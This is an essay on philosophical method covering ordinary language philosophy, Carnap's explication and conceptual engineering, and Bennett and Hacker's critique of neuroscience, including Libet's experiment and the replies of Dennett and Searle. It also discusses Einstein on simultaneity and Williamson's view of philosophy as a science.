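Cavell, in *Must We Mean What We Say?*, replied that native speakers do not generally need evidence for what people say in their language, because they are the source of the evidence. A linguist who writes a grammar of English gets his sentences from them. Cavell compares their knowledge with knowing what time we have dinner on Sundays, which we can tell a guest without checking any records. He accepts that speakers are sometimes unsure, and thinks it a good policy to ask someone else, but he sees no need for a poll to decide between Ryle and Austin. The example of the gift refutes Ryle's generalisation, and Ryle could have thought of it himself, and very nearly did. Schwenkler, in *Knowledge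 of Language as Self-Knowledge*, points out that a few pages later Ryle contrasts soldiers who volunteer with conscripts, and says that blame need not come into it.

Jerry Fodor and Jerrold Katz objected in 1963 that Cavell had confused speaking a language with describing how people speak it. A native speaker can hardly fail at the first, but he can easily be wrong about the second. Hacker's own example of "nearly" and "almost" supports them, since his audiences never misused the words but could not state the rule. So a speaker's authority is much better for particular sentences than for generalisations. Cavell claimed a little more, that speakers are also entitled to say what we imply by a sentence. He proposed that when we ask whether an action was voluntary, we imply that there is something "fishy" about it. We might ask this about a man who gives the local policeman a thousand-dollar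 cheque at Christmas instead of the usual bottle.

Zahorec, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Corpora and Ordinary Language*, compared Ryle's claim with a hundred uses of "voluntary", chosen at random from a large collection of British speech and writing. In 53 of them the word did not describe an action, as in "the voluntary sector". In 46 of the other 47, most of the five researchers judged that the speaker did not suggest that anyone was at fault or ought not to have acted. One passage praises a woman for her voluntary work with a charity that takes pets to visit people. Schwenkler notes that such examples refute Cavell as well as Ryle, because there is nothing fishy about voluntary work.

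So two philosophers with a very good ear for English were wrong about a common word, which seriously weakens any claim that speakers can state their own rules without checking. But the researchers also relied on their knowledge of English when they judged what each speaker was suggesting. And anyone who reads the words "voluntary work" can see without statistics that Ryle was wrong. Schwenkler concludes that the examples remind us of something we already knew how to do. The collection was useful mainly because it contained examples that Ryle had not thought of. He had been thinking about accusations and excuses, and Wittgenstein had warned against such a "one-sided diet" of examples (593).

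### Is a speaker like a chess master?

Hacker says that a philosopher doesn't need a survey to know what makes sense, just as a chess master doesn't need to ask other players for the rules of chess and a champion footballer doesn't need to ask the man in the street what counts as a goal. The comparison is right in one important respect, since someone who states a rule is not predicting what people will do. If a survey found that many beginners move their pawns backwards, we would conclude that they were playing incorrectly, and the rule would stay the same.

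But chess has written rules. In a 1974 match against Anatoly Karpov, the grandmaster Viktor Korchnoi asked the arbiter whether he could castle while his rook was under attack, and the arbiter said he could. Korchnoi had played for decades without being sure of this rule, but the arbiter could settle the matter because the rules were written down. English has no such text. Dictionaries record how people use words, and their editors change them when people's use changes. So when Hacker and Marconi disagree about "understand", no arbiter can settle the matter.

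Hacker also denies that there can be hypotheses about what does and doesn't make sense. In his view, we never have to investigate whether a phrase is meaningful. Yet Korchnoi had to investigate whether a move in chess was legal, and he found out. What makes sense may not depend on any hidden fact, but a description of what makes sense can still be a bad guess, as Ryle's was.

The rules of chess cover every position that can arise, but the rules for using a word may not cover every case. Suppose a machine turns a person into two exact copies. Is each of them the same person as the original? Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, say that we do not know how to answer, because our concept of a person does not cover such cases, and that there is no correct answer. If so, two people who give opposite answers may both be competent speakers. This limits the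 philosopher's authority over such imagined cases, which many philosophers like to use as examples.

Marconi lists three difficulties for anyone who wants to find the rules by observing how people talk. It is unclear whom to observe (experts or anybody, a few people or many), what to observe (everyday talk in all its variety or a selection of typical examples), and how to get from what people do to the rule they are following. Kripke made the last difficulty famous with an example from arithmetic. Suppose a girl has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit the rule "Add the numbers if both are smaller than 57, and otherwise say 5".

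Marconi says Wittgenstein thought we could overcome all three difficulties by reflecting, with enough imagination, on what we would say in various situations. This is a fair answer about what to observe, as long as we remember how Ryle's imagination failed him. Whom to observe matters less than it seems to when a philosopher is talking to someone who is puzzled. Schwenkler takes the "we" in "what we say" to mean the people in the conversation, so Augustine only has to recognise how he talks about time himself, not know how everyone in the Roman Empire did. On this view, the authority belongs to people who can say "we", while a foreign linguist can only report what English speakers say. It is not obvious which a language model resembles. But if the other person does not recognise the description, the philosopher needs some reason to think he speaks for the community.

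Kripke's example is less worrying for a philosopher than it looks, because besides giving answers, the girl can explain what adding is and would reject 5 as the sum of 60 and 70. Hacker counts such explanations, along with correct use, as showing that someone knows what a word means.

The problem is harder in more ordinary cases. Philosophers often notice that we do not say something and infer that it makes no sense, but Grice argued that people may leave a thing unsaid because it is too obvious to mention. For example, nobody says "This morning I made breakfast voluntarily". Grice would say that the sentence is true on most mornings, and odd because it suggests that someone might have forced the speaker. Schwenkler disagrees. He thinks that "voluntarily" has a meaning here only if it rules out something definite, such as someone holding a gun to the speaker's head or paying her, and he invites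 the reader to try to mean it in any other way.

This example is hard to settle, but Grice's point does not apply to some of Hacker's other reminders about belief. That we do not say "in a state of believing" is weak evidence, because "believing" is shorter and conveys as much. But if someone told us that a telephone call had interrupted his believing that Paris is in France, we would have no idea what he meant, rather than thinking that he was stating the obvious. Such incomprehension is much better evidence that a sentence breaks a rule.

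Hansen suggests that philosophers could avoid these difficulties by treating their claims about what we say as proposals. A mother may say "We send thank-you cards in this family" even if her family usually forgets. Counting the cards would be beside the point, though one of her children might tell her that it is not for her to decide. Similarly, Ryle and Austin would be proposing that we use "voluntary" in a certain way, and they would succeed if we agreed. Schwenkler objects that philosophers have no authority to tell others how to use their words. Hacker could not accept Hansen's suggestion, because he insists that philosophers describe the rules rather than make them. And if philosophers can make proposals about our concepts, it is unclear why they should propose only the ones we already have.

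### Carnap's replacements

Rudolf Carnap thought that replacing concepts was one of a philosopher's main tasks. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he used the term "explication" for replacing a concept that is too vague for some purpose with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap wanted the new concept to meet four conditions, each a matter of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in the intended cases, have exact rules, be fruitful (for instance by helping scientists to state laws), and be as simple as the other conditions allow. The new concept can be less similar to the old one if that makes it more fruitful. For example, people once called whales fish, but zoologists found a concept of fish that excludes whales more useful.

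Carnap's own best example is "confirm". Scientists say that an observation confirms a hypothesis, and two principles about this seem obvious:

1. An observation confirms any hypothesis from which it follows.
2. An observation that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows from the hypothesis.

The hypothesis "It rained in Oslo today and the moon is made of cheese" implies that it rained in Oslo today, so by the first principle the rain confirms the hypothesis. It also implies that the moon is made of cheese, so by the second principle the rain confirms that the moon is made of cheese. We could show in the same way that anything confirms anything. Carl Hempel drew attention to this kind of result in 1945.

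Carnap replaced "confirm" with two concepts defined in terms of probability. An observation E may *make* a hypothesis H probable, so that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above a chosen level, such as 0.9. Or E may *raise* the probability of H, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the observation. Suppose that the probability of rain in Oslo is one half, that the probability that the moon is made of cheese is one in a million, and that neither has any influence on the other.

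| Hypothesis | Probability before it rains | Probability after it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in Oslo and a cheese moon | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A cheese moon | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If "confirm" means "raise the probability of", the first principle holds but the second fails, because the rain raises the probability of the combined hypothesis without raising the probability of a cheese moon. If it means "make probable", the second principle holds, because whatever follows from a very probable hypothesis is at least as probable. But the first fails, because the combined hypothesis is still extremely improbable after the rain. No single sense of "confirm" makes both principles true, so the absurd conclusion does not follow. The distinction is easy to miss, and Carnap admitted in the preface to his second edition that he had sometimes missed it in the first.

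P. F. Strawson objected that this procedure does not help with most philosophical problems. If someone is puzzled by a concept that we use outside science, giving him an exact concept for use in science is only "to change the subject". He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that there is no sharp line between everyday and scientific concepts, and that people often only think they know how to use the everyday ones, as with "motion" in Zeno's paradoxes. Schroeder and Preston answer that it was a philosopher who got into difficulty with "motion". There may be nothing wrong with a tool that only gives trouble when someone uses it for a strange purpose.

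They add a dilemma. Suppose we cannot tell whether a statement is true, and we replace a vague word in it with an exact one. If the new word differs from the old one in a way that matters, proving the new statement does not settle the old one. If the words do not differ in such a way, we could have settled the old statement without the new word.

This is a strong argument against anyone who hopes to answer the old question by answering the new one. But Carnap was doing something else when he showed that "confirm" had been used for two ideas, and that each of the two principles is true of a different one. Wittgenstein did much the same when he separated two uses of "measure". Strawson himself accepted that an invented concept can be useful for comparison with an ordinary one, which seems to be all that Carnap's example requires. So the two methods are less opposed than Carnap and Strawson's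 disagreement would suggest.

### When to keep the old concept

Hacker replies to Carnap that replacing an expression cannot remove a confusion about it. He says that philosophers have to examine the concepts we have, "not one that we do not have". The reply works when the puzzle is about the old concept. For example, physicists define a second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a caesium atom. This definition is exact and very fruitful, but it doesn't solve Augustine's puzzle about measuring time, because he could still ask how anyone can count periods that have already gone.

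Hacker's reply works less well when a concept confuses nobody but serves people badly. Carnap's successors call their work "conceptual engineering", and many of them deal with social and political concepts. The American philosopher Sally Haslanger asked in 2000 what concepts of gender and race would be most useful to people trying to end injustice. Her answer for gender was, roughly, that women are those whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. It follows that, in Haslanger's sense, someone whom nobody subordinates in this way is not a woman, and a just society would have no women. This would be wrong as a description of how English speakers use "woman", but Haslanger did not intend it as one, so reminding her how we use the word does not refute her. Her critics have to argue that the new concept would not serve its purpose,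 or that the purpose is a bad one.

Even a useful concept has no effect if nobody uses it. In *Fixing Language* (2018) the philosopher Herman Cappelen argued that we have very little control over what our words mean, though he thought philosophers should still try to improve them. Chemists may have changed the rule for "water", but people already took their word about substances, whereas few people take a philosopher's word about gender. Keeping the old word for a new concept can also cause confusion, because people will go on drawing the old conclusions from it. Hacker's advice to explain the new use and avoid those conclusions applies to philosophers as much as to scientists.

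Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, is dissatisfied with both conceptual analysis and conceptual engineering. He points out that scientists also reflect on their concepts, and asks what a philosopher knows about those concepts that the scientists do not. He adds that if philosophers decide what makes sense before any investigation begins, it is unclear how anyone could check their decisions. Conceptual engineers need a standard for calling one concept better than another. If they find it in the nature of things, they need a theory of objective moral facts. If they do not, they have trouble explaining why anyone else should accept their choice.

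Stokhof suggests that many concepts "travel" between practices and change a little on the way. We explain why a friend is angry, why an experiment failed, and how to solve an equation, and none of these is the only real kind of explanation. On his view, a philosopher helps people see more of these possibilities and does not claim to know which is correct. His account describes "explanation" well, and Hacker would accept much of it. But it is less helpful when people draw conclusions from one use of a word that hold only for another, as Augustine did with "measure", because that is a mistake and a philosopher ought to be able to say so. It also offers little to someone like Haslanger, who thinks a concept does harm and wants to get rid of it.

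### Technical words

Hacker does not think ordinary speakers can overrule experts, though critics often suppose he does. One critic asked why we should follow the man on the Clapham omnibus, who stands for the reasonable person in English law, instead of the educated scientist. Hacker replies that ordinary language has no such privilege. A philosopher puzzled by the theory of infinite sets has to look at how mathematicians use their terms, and the man on the bus cannot help him with those, or with "quark" or "meson". But most philosophical problems are about words such as "mind", "cause" and "belief", which belong to no particular theory. When chemists gave up the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, they no longer needed the word, but there is no theory whose failure would leave us without a use for "belief".

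Some philosophers would dispute the last point, because they think our everyday talk about beliefs is itself a rough theory of behaviour. Marconi raised a different doubt, asking whether our ordinary use of "mind" is isolated from scientific theories about the mind and the brain. Hacker answers that we should examine technical uses where a word is technical and ordinary uses where it is not. This does not quite answer Marconi, since words move between the two. Engineers used "stress" for the force per unit area inside a material. Physiologists then took it up for the body's response to demands on it, and now people say they are stressed when they have too much to do. Talk of brains deciding things could enter ordinary use in the same way, and a description of that use would then have to include it.

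A word's history therefore does not show which rules a particular speaker is following. The conclusions he draws are better evidence. An engineer who says that a beam is under stress and calculates when it will break is using the technical word, but he would not be if he concluded that the beam needed a rest.

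## Can philosophy correct science, and can the methods of science mislead philosophy?

When neuroscientists say that the brain decides things, they are using an everyday word in a scientific setting, and Hacker thinks the result is nonsense. Wittgenstein worried more about the influence of science on philosophy. He thought that philosophers admire science, try to answer their own questions with its methods, and end up doing metaphysics.

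### The craving for generality

In the *Blue Book* Wittgenstein explains why philosophers are seldom content to describe particular uses of words. They have a "craving for generality", which he traces to four tendencies:

1. They look for something that all the things we call by one name have in common, as with games.
2. They suppose that someone who has learned the word "leaf" must have a general picture of a leaf in his mind, different from a picture of any particular leaf.
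3. They confuse a mental state in the sense of a conscious experience, such as toothache, with a mental state in the sense of a condition of some hidden mental mechanism.
4. They are preoccupied with the method of science, by which he means explaining natural phenomena by as few basic laws as possible.

Wittgenstein calls the preoccupation with science "the real source of metaphysics". The preoccupation is easy to understand, since Newton explained falling apples, the tides and the orbit of the Moon by one law of gravitation. Hume modelled his account of the mind on Newton's account of gravity, as Moyal-Sharrock (2017) points out in *The Myth of the Quietist Wittgenstein*. Hume's principle was that ideas attract one another when they are alike, close together, or related as cause and effect. But it does not let us predict what anybody will think next, whereas Newton's law gave astronomers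 predictions they could check.

Philosophers also ask questions in the form of scientific ones. "Are there sense data?" looks like "Are there black holes?", but astronomers can say what they would observe if there were black holes. Wittgenstein asks how we could find out whether there are sense data. Two philosophers looking at a tomato may disagree about whether they are directly aware of a red patch in the mind or simply see a tomato, and neither can settle the disagreement by looking more closely.

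Another borrowed habit is to infer a hidden mechanism. Wittgenstein imagines someone who watches an amoeba put out arms, eat and divide, and concludes that protoplasm must be a very strange substance. We are similarly impressed that we can think of a man thousands of miles away, and we conclude that the mind must be a strange medium. But a missing causal explanation is not what puzzled us, so a discovery about the medium would not help. Wittgenstein calls our puzzle "a muddle felt as a problem". He does not object to psychologists who build a model of the mind to explain behaviour, because both their questions and their method are scientific.

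Wittgenstein also complains of a "contemptuous attitude towards the particular case". Suppose a man expects a friend to tea between four o'clock and half past. He looks at his diary, puts out two cups, wonders whether the friend smokes, and begins to feel impatient. He need not do any of this for the whole half hour, and on another day he might do none of it. A philosopher looking for the essence of expecting will dismiss these details, although they would help him understand the word.

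Wittgenstein's diagnosis is more useful as a warning than as an account of where metaphysics came from. Plato was doing metaphysics two thousand years before Newton, and if he had a model it was probably geometry. Generalising can't itself be the mistake, because Wittgenstein often does it. Moyal-Sharrock collects examples from his late remarks on psychology, such as his suggestion that we can use spot checks to find out whether a state of consciousness is continuing, but not whether a disposition is. Hacker's argument that believing is not a mental state depends on generalisations like this. The mistake is to decide, before looking at the cases, that one account must fit them all. A philosopher could pick up this habit from science, and perhaps a machine trained on scientific writing could too, but people who have never read any science make the same mistake.

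### Confusion where language is hard at work

Wittgenstein thought that scientists could be conceptually confused too. Near the end of the *Investigations* he wrote that psychology has experimental methods and conceptual confusion. He denied that this was because psychology is a young science, since physics was not like this when it was young. Because psychologists have experiments, they think they can solve the problems that trouble them, but "problem and method pass one another by".

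Hacker's objection to the mirror test shows how philosophy might correct science. Zoologists put a mark on an animal's face and give it a mirror. Some chimpanzees and elephants touch the mark on their own bodies, and zoologists have concluded that these animals are self-conscious. Hacker replies that recognising one's face in a mirror has no more to do with self-consciousness than recognising one's hand in it. The experiment shows that the animal can tell whose body it is looking at. Zoologists cannot find out whether this ability is self-consciousness, or some part of it, by testing more animals.

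Wittgenstein also wrote that the confusions which concern philosophers arise when language is idling, not when it is doing work (132). This fits poorly with his remark about psychology, and Hacker rejects it. Hacker thinks it is more or less true of a philosopher who says time is unreal, since that philosopher still uses "time" like everyone else. But confused scientists design experiments around their confusion. Hacker even thinks confusion has affected the treatment of autistic children, because psychologists say these children have failed to develop a "theory of mind", a claim he considers literally nonsense.

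That seems too quick. In a test from the 1980s, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and go away. Another doll moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where the first doll will look for it. Most of the autistic children in the original study pointed to the box. Many psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean only the ability this test measures, which is allowing for other people's beliefs. It makes sense to say that a child finds that difficult. Hacker has a better case against someone who concludes that non-autistic children have worked out a set of hypotheses about minds, and that autistic children need lessons in the theory.

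### The mereological fallacy

Hacker made his most detailed criticism of a science in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, his book with the neuroscientist Max Bennett. They accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", from the Greek word for "part". *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (Bennett and Hacker, 2006) explains this as the mistake of ascribing to a part of an animal what makes sense only of the whole animal. They argue that a woman thinks, decides and remembers, and that her brain does none of these things, although she could not do them without it, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. One of their examples, given in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, is J. Z. Young's statement that the brain contains knowledge "just as knowledge can be recorded in books or computers".

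Bennett and Hacker take their principle from Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees, is blind or has sensations. To find out whether a small girl thinks the cat is under the sofa, we can watch whether she toddles over and looks there. Nothing a part of her brain could do would count as looking under a sofa. They hold that we can ascribe a thought only to something that could show it. This does not mean that thinking is just behaving, since the girl may think the cat is there and sit still. Verbs of sensation are a partial exception, because a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

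Bennett and Hacker also offer a historical explanation of the fallacy. Some leading neuroscientists of the early and middle twentieth century, such as Charles Sherrington and John Eccles, believed, like Descartes, in a mind separate from the body. Their successors gave up the immaterial mind but attributed to the brain most of what Descartes had attributed to the mind. A critical review of the book, also titled *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, argues that Descartes himself could not have committed the fallacy, because a dualist cannot intelligibly say that the soul is part of a human being. Bennett and Hacker accept that the mind is not literally a part, and say that only attributing these things to the brain is strictly a mistake about parts.

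In an endnote they concede that it is "not strictly a fallacy" either, since a fallacy is a bad argument and this is a way of speaking, but they say it leads to bad arguments. Whether they are right about that matters more than whether the way of speaking is nonsense, because a scientist could use an odd phrase for years without drawing a false conclusion from it.

### Libet and the 350 milliseconds

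The American physiologist Benjamin Libet did the best-known experiment of this kind. In the 1960s Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had found that a slow electrical change, the "readiness potential", appears on the scalp before people make a voluntary movement. Libet wanted to know whether it starts before or after the person feels that she is about to move. In the experiment that he and three colleagues published in 1983:

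1. A volunteer watched a spot of light that went round a clock face every 2.56 seconds.
2. She flexed her wrist or fingers whenever she felt like it, without planning the moment in advance.
3. After each movement she reported where the spot had been when she first felt the wish to move.
4. Electrodes on her scalp recorded electrical activity in the brain, and others on her arm showed when the muscle became active.
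5. The experimenters averaged the recordings from about forty movements, because the readiness potential is too small to see in one.

When the volunteers had not planned ahead, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. By their own reports, the wish to move came about 200 milliseconds before, which leaves the 350-millisecond gap that Hacker mentions. Libet concluded that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least prepares to start it, before the person is aware of any decision. He thought people might still have free will, because they could veto the movement in the time left.

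Hacker calls it nonsense to say that the brain decides before we feel any decision. This objection does not achieve much on its own, because Libet could say instead that electrical activity leading to the movement begins 350 milliseconds before the person reports a wish to move. That claim does not attribute a decision to the brain, and many people would find it just as disturbing.

The idea of *feeling* a decision is more important. The finding seems to threaten free will only if a voluntary movement has to begin with a conscious wish to move, which is close to the theory that Ryle attacked in *The Concept of Mind*. Someone who picks up a pen to sign a letter does so voluntarily, usually without feeling any wish to move her fingers. People often feel an urge to sneeze, but sneezing is not voluntary. Libet's volunteers had also agreed, before the recording began, to move their wrists from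 time to time, so it is strange to look for their decision only in the last half second before each movement. No measurement of the brain could show that voluntary movements must begin with a felt wish, so a philosopher who questions that assumption is doing something Libet's experiment could not.

Scientists have found a different weakness in Libet's experiment. Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the volunteers moved when random fluctuations in their brain activity crossed a threshold. Libet's team averaged only recordings that ended in a movement, working backwards from the movement. Such an average will rise gradually even if nothing was settled when the rise began. If this is right, Libet was wrong about when the brain started the movement, and no reminder about the use of "decide" could have shown it. It also weakens the charge that Libet's claim was nonsense, since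 nonsense cannot turn out to be false. Hacker could reply that Schurger's evidence counts only against the sensible claim that Libet should have made. But if other scientists easily understood that claim from Libet's words, his wording did little harm.

### Dennett and Searle

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle replied to Bennett and Hacker at a three-hour session of the American Philosophical Association. Sage's *Neuroscience and Philosophy* reviews the 2007 book that came out of the session.

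Dennett agrees that a brain does not believe or decide in the full sense. But he thinks it is an empirical fact that parts of the brain do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing", and that the likeness justifies stretching the words. A young child can "sort of" believe her father is a doctor before she knows much about doctors. Dennett says a part of a brain can likewise sort of believe there is an open door a few feet ahead. He calls this taking the "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and aims to predict what it will do.

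If we explain how a woman sees by saying that something in her brain looks at a picture, we still have to explain how that thing sees. The philosopher Anthony Kenny called this the homunculus fallacy, after the Latin for "little man". Dennett's answer, as Balderas Rosas (2014) describes it in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, is to ascribe simpler and simpler psychological capacities to the parts, so the explanation can end with parts that merely switch on and off.

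Bennett and Hacker reply that the child says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office, and no part of a brain can do anything like that. They add that brains are at least as much like oceans, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. They also ask whether a "sort of" belief gives part of the brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They accept that scientists often extend a concept successfully, as when physicists modelled electricity on the flow of water, but they see no comparable success here. Garvey suggested to Hacker that this is only a useful fiction, like saying that a computer wants to install an update. Hacker replied that it would then be harmless, but that neuroscientists offer it as an explanation.

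The joke about oceans misses Dennett's point, which was about what parts of the brain do, not how they look. There has been at least one comparable success. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire only when the rat is in a particular place, and O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later proposed that the hippocampus contains a "cognitive map". Bennett and Hacker say about a similar case that finding a mapping is not finding a map, because a map needs a reader who knows its conventions. But neuroscientists can explain that by "cognitive map" they mean that the cells' firing varies with the rat's position and that the rat depends on these cells to find its way. They have tested both claims many times, and neither implies that there is a reader inside the rat.

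Bennett and Hacker also compare information in the brain with information in a tree trunk. We can work out a tree's age from its rings, although nobody recorded it there. But a tree does not use its rings to do anything, whereas a rat seems to use its hippocampus to find its way, since it has trouble doing so when the hippocampus is damaged. This gives neuroscientists some reason to speak of information in the brain, and that reason does not apply to trees.

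Wittgenstein was more relaxed about such phrases than Hacker is. In the *Blue Book* he asks whether it is nonsense to say that thought takes place in the head, and answers "Certainly not", as long as we give the phrase a sense. He imagines a probe that wipes out a small part of what a man sees whenever it reaches a certain point in his brain. We might then say that the man sees a book "three inches behind my left eye". Wittgenstein warns us only against thinking that we have found the real place of seeing or thinking. Bennett and Hacker are right that "In the prefrontal lobes" is never the answer to "Where did she decide to get married?", but a neuroscientist who asks where deciding takes place may be asking something else.

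Their criticism works better where psychological words take the place of an explanation. Hacker told Garvey that we cannot explain why someone cannot see by saying that his brain cannot see. They find the same fault in research on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In one test, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux presented a snow scene to the right half of a patient's brain and a chicken's claw to the left half, and asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left, and explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. On Gazzaniga's account, the left hemisphere, which controls speech, did not know about the snow and made up a reason.

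Bennett and Hacker think that the severed fibres and the different functions of the two hemispheres explain part of what happened, and that calling a hemisphere ignorant adds nothing. We can do without the word and say instead that the signals from the snow scene did not reach the parts of the brain on which speech depends. But Gazzaniga also hypothesised that the system which produces our explanations often does so without access to the real causes of what we do. This hypothesis goes beyond the facts about the fibres, and psychologists can test it. We can keep it without supposing that there are two knowers in the patient's skull.

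Searle went further than Dennett, since he holds that consciousness is literally a property of the brain. He had three main objections.

Searle said that there is no mistake about parts and wholes, because the brain is part of a person's body and not of the person. Bennett and Hacker reply that Jack's brain is part of Jack, just as his legs are. Even if Searle were right about this, it could still be true that people, not brains, decide things.

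He also accused them of confusing the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. They answer that they never denied people can be in pain without showing it. *Do Brains Think?*, a study of the debate, agrees that the charge of behaviourism fails. It finds a stronger objection in Quine's naturalism, which denies a strict division between psychological and neurological categories.

Searle's last objection to Bennett and Hacker was that nobody who accepted their view could investigate how processes in the brain cause conscious visual experiences. They reply that scientists can still find out which structures an animal needs to see, and what happens in them when it does. They are right, but this makes it harder for them to maintain that conceptual confusion has held science back, because an experimenter can change his wording and carry on with the same experiments.

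Their best evidence for damage is a list of questions that they think have no answer, including the "binding problem". Different parts of the brain respond to an object's colour, shape and movement, and scientists ask how the brain combines these into a single image. Bennett and Hacker reply that the brain does not make an image, so there is nothing to combine. Yet some patients with brain damage, when shown a red circle and a blue square, report a blue circle. Bennett and Hacker are right that talk of an image is misleading, but it is still reasonable to ask what normally prevents this mistake.

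### Later rounds

*The Nonsense View*, a book chapter from 2018, holds that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards and that neuroscientists who know about it do not accept it. Their standards could count against them because Hacker defers to experts about technical words. If neuroscientists say that cells "signal" or "represent" something, agree on when to say so, and draw only conclusions that their evidence supports, then the words have a use, and the philosopher's task is to describe it. Bennett and Hacker reply that neuroscientists use the words in the ordinary sense. This was plausible for Young, who compared the brain with a book, but it has to be shown for each author.

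Some neuroscientists accept the criticism. Bennett is a neuroscientist himself, and several professors of neurology recommend the second edition of Bennett and Hacker's *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2022), although their comments appear on the cover, where publishers print only praise. The new edition extends the discussion of Libet to his successors and adds an appendix of replies to critics. It also has a chapter on theories of consciousness, such as Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information in a system. One section is about the ambiguity of "information". In the everyday sense, a letter contains information if someone can learn something from it. In the mathematical sense of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, the amount of information depends on how many different signals could have been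 sent, so a string of random characters can contain more of it than a sentence. Anyone who argues from one sense to the other makes the same kind of mistake that Wittgenstein found in Augustine.

Research on consciousness still seems to fit Wittgenstein's description of psychology. In 2025 researchers published a test of Tononi's theory and its main rival, global workspace theory, according to which we are conscious of information when it becomes available throughout the brain. Supporters of both had agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted. The results contradicted important predictions of both, but neither side gave up its theory. This does not prove that the theories are confused, since scientists often keep a theory after a bad result. But part of the dispute is about what should count as being conscious of something, and more brain scans may not settle that.

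### Einstein on simultaneity

Hacker calls philosophy a "Tribunal of Reason", where philosophers may bring scientists who have talked nonsense. He thinks scientists can give philosophers new problems but can never solve their old ones. Moyal-Sharrock sees the relation as more cooperative. She thinks philosophers should make sure that scientists enter the laboratory with clear concepts, and she quotes Wittgenstein's remark that a new arrangement of what we already know might "give a new direction to scientific investigation". But in perhaps the most famous case of a scientific concept that needed clarifying, a physicist clarified it.

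In 1905 Albert Einstein asked what it means to say that two events in different places happen at the same time. This is easy to say for events that are close together, as when we see a train arrive as the hand of the station clock reaches seven. For a distant event we need a clock at the other place, and we need to know that it agrees with ours. Einstein proposed a rule in which a flash of light travels from clock A to clock B, where a mirror reflects it back to A. If the flash leaves A at t₁ and returns at t₂, the clocks agree if B showed (t₁ + t₂)/2 when the flash arrived. For example, if the flash leaves ten seconds after noon and returns twenty seconds after noon, B should have shown fifteen seconds after noon.

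Einstein combined this rule with two assumptions, that the laws of physics are the same for everyone who is moving steadily and that light has the same speed for all of them. He later explained the result by imagining lightning striking both ends of a moving train. Light from both strikes reaches a man on the embankment, halfway between them, at the same moment, so for him the strikes were simultaneous. A woman sitting in the middle of the train is moving towards the light from the front and away from the light from the back, so the light from the front reaches her first. Measured along the train, the light from each end travelled the same distance at the same speed, so for her the front strike happened first. Neither of them is mistaken. If the train is a kilometre long and travels at 300 kilometres an hour, they disagree by about a trillionth of a second, which is why nobody had noticed.

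A Wittgensteinian can describe Einstein's work on simultaneity as a conceptual clarification followed by physics. People thought "at the same time" had a settled use for distant events because it had one for nearby events. Wittgenstein discusses a similar mistake in the *Blue Book*, where someone who can say where he sees a tree in his visual field then asks where he sees the visual field itself, without having given the new question a sense. The book opens by suggesting that we can understand what length is by asking how we measure it, and Einstein asked much the same about time. He noticed that a rule was missing and supplied one, and experimenters later tested his assumptions about light. Hacker could add that supplying new rules for physics is a physicist's job, not a philosopher's.

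A critic will say that the two parts cannot be separated like this. If we could send signals that arrived instantly, we could set all our clocks by them, and everyone would agree about which events were simultaneous, however they were moving. So the old concept fails because of a fact about the world. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz developed a theory that, after some corrections, gives the same predictions as Einstein's. It kept one true time, the time of anyone at rest in the ether, a medium nobody could detect. If "truly simultaneous" were nonsense, Lorentz's theory would have been nonsense too. But physicists understood it, and most came to prefer Einstein's because it was simpler and did without the ether.

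A Wittgensteinian can answer that physicists had no use for the phrase "truly simultaneous" once they had adopted Einstein's rule. That is true, but it was a result of their choice, not the reason for it. They chose the new concept the way they would choose a theory.

Wittgenstein's account of grammar can allow for this, since he accepted that facts about the world can make a rule useful or useless. The same case is harder to reconcile with Hacker's tribunal. Einstein said that reading Hume and the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach had helped him, so philosophy did contribute to physics. But he knew which concept to examine because of a difficulty in the theory of electricity and magnetism. A philosopher who knew nothing of that theory would have had no reason to question the ordinary use of "at the same time", and might well have defended it by reminding Einstein how people speak.

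## Why does Williamson think philosophy is a science, and how strong is his case?

Timothy Williamson thinks philosophers should choose between theories in much the way that physicists chose Einstein's theory over Lorentz's. He was Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford when his book *The Philosophy of Philosophy* came out in 2007, and he has defended its main claims ever since. He calls his view anti-exceptionalism because it gives philosophy no special status among kinds of inquiry. On this view, philosophers seek knowledge, as other inquirers do. They want to know about knowledge or time themselves, not about the words "knowledge" and "time", and the best theory is the one that best explains what we already know.

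### A science without experiments

Williamson thinks philosophy can be a science without experiments. In *Armchair Philosophy* (2019), he takes mathematics as his model, since mathematicians work without experiments and are considered no less rigorous than physicists. Every mathematical proof starts from first principles that are accepted without proof and need some other justification, so the comparison can hold even though philosophers can seldom prove anything.

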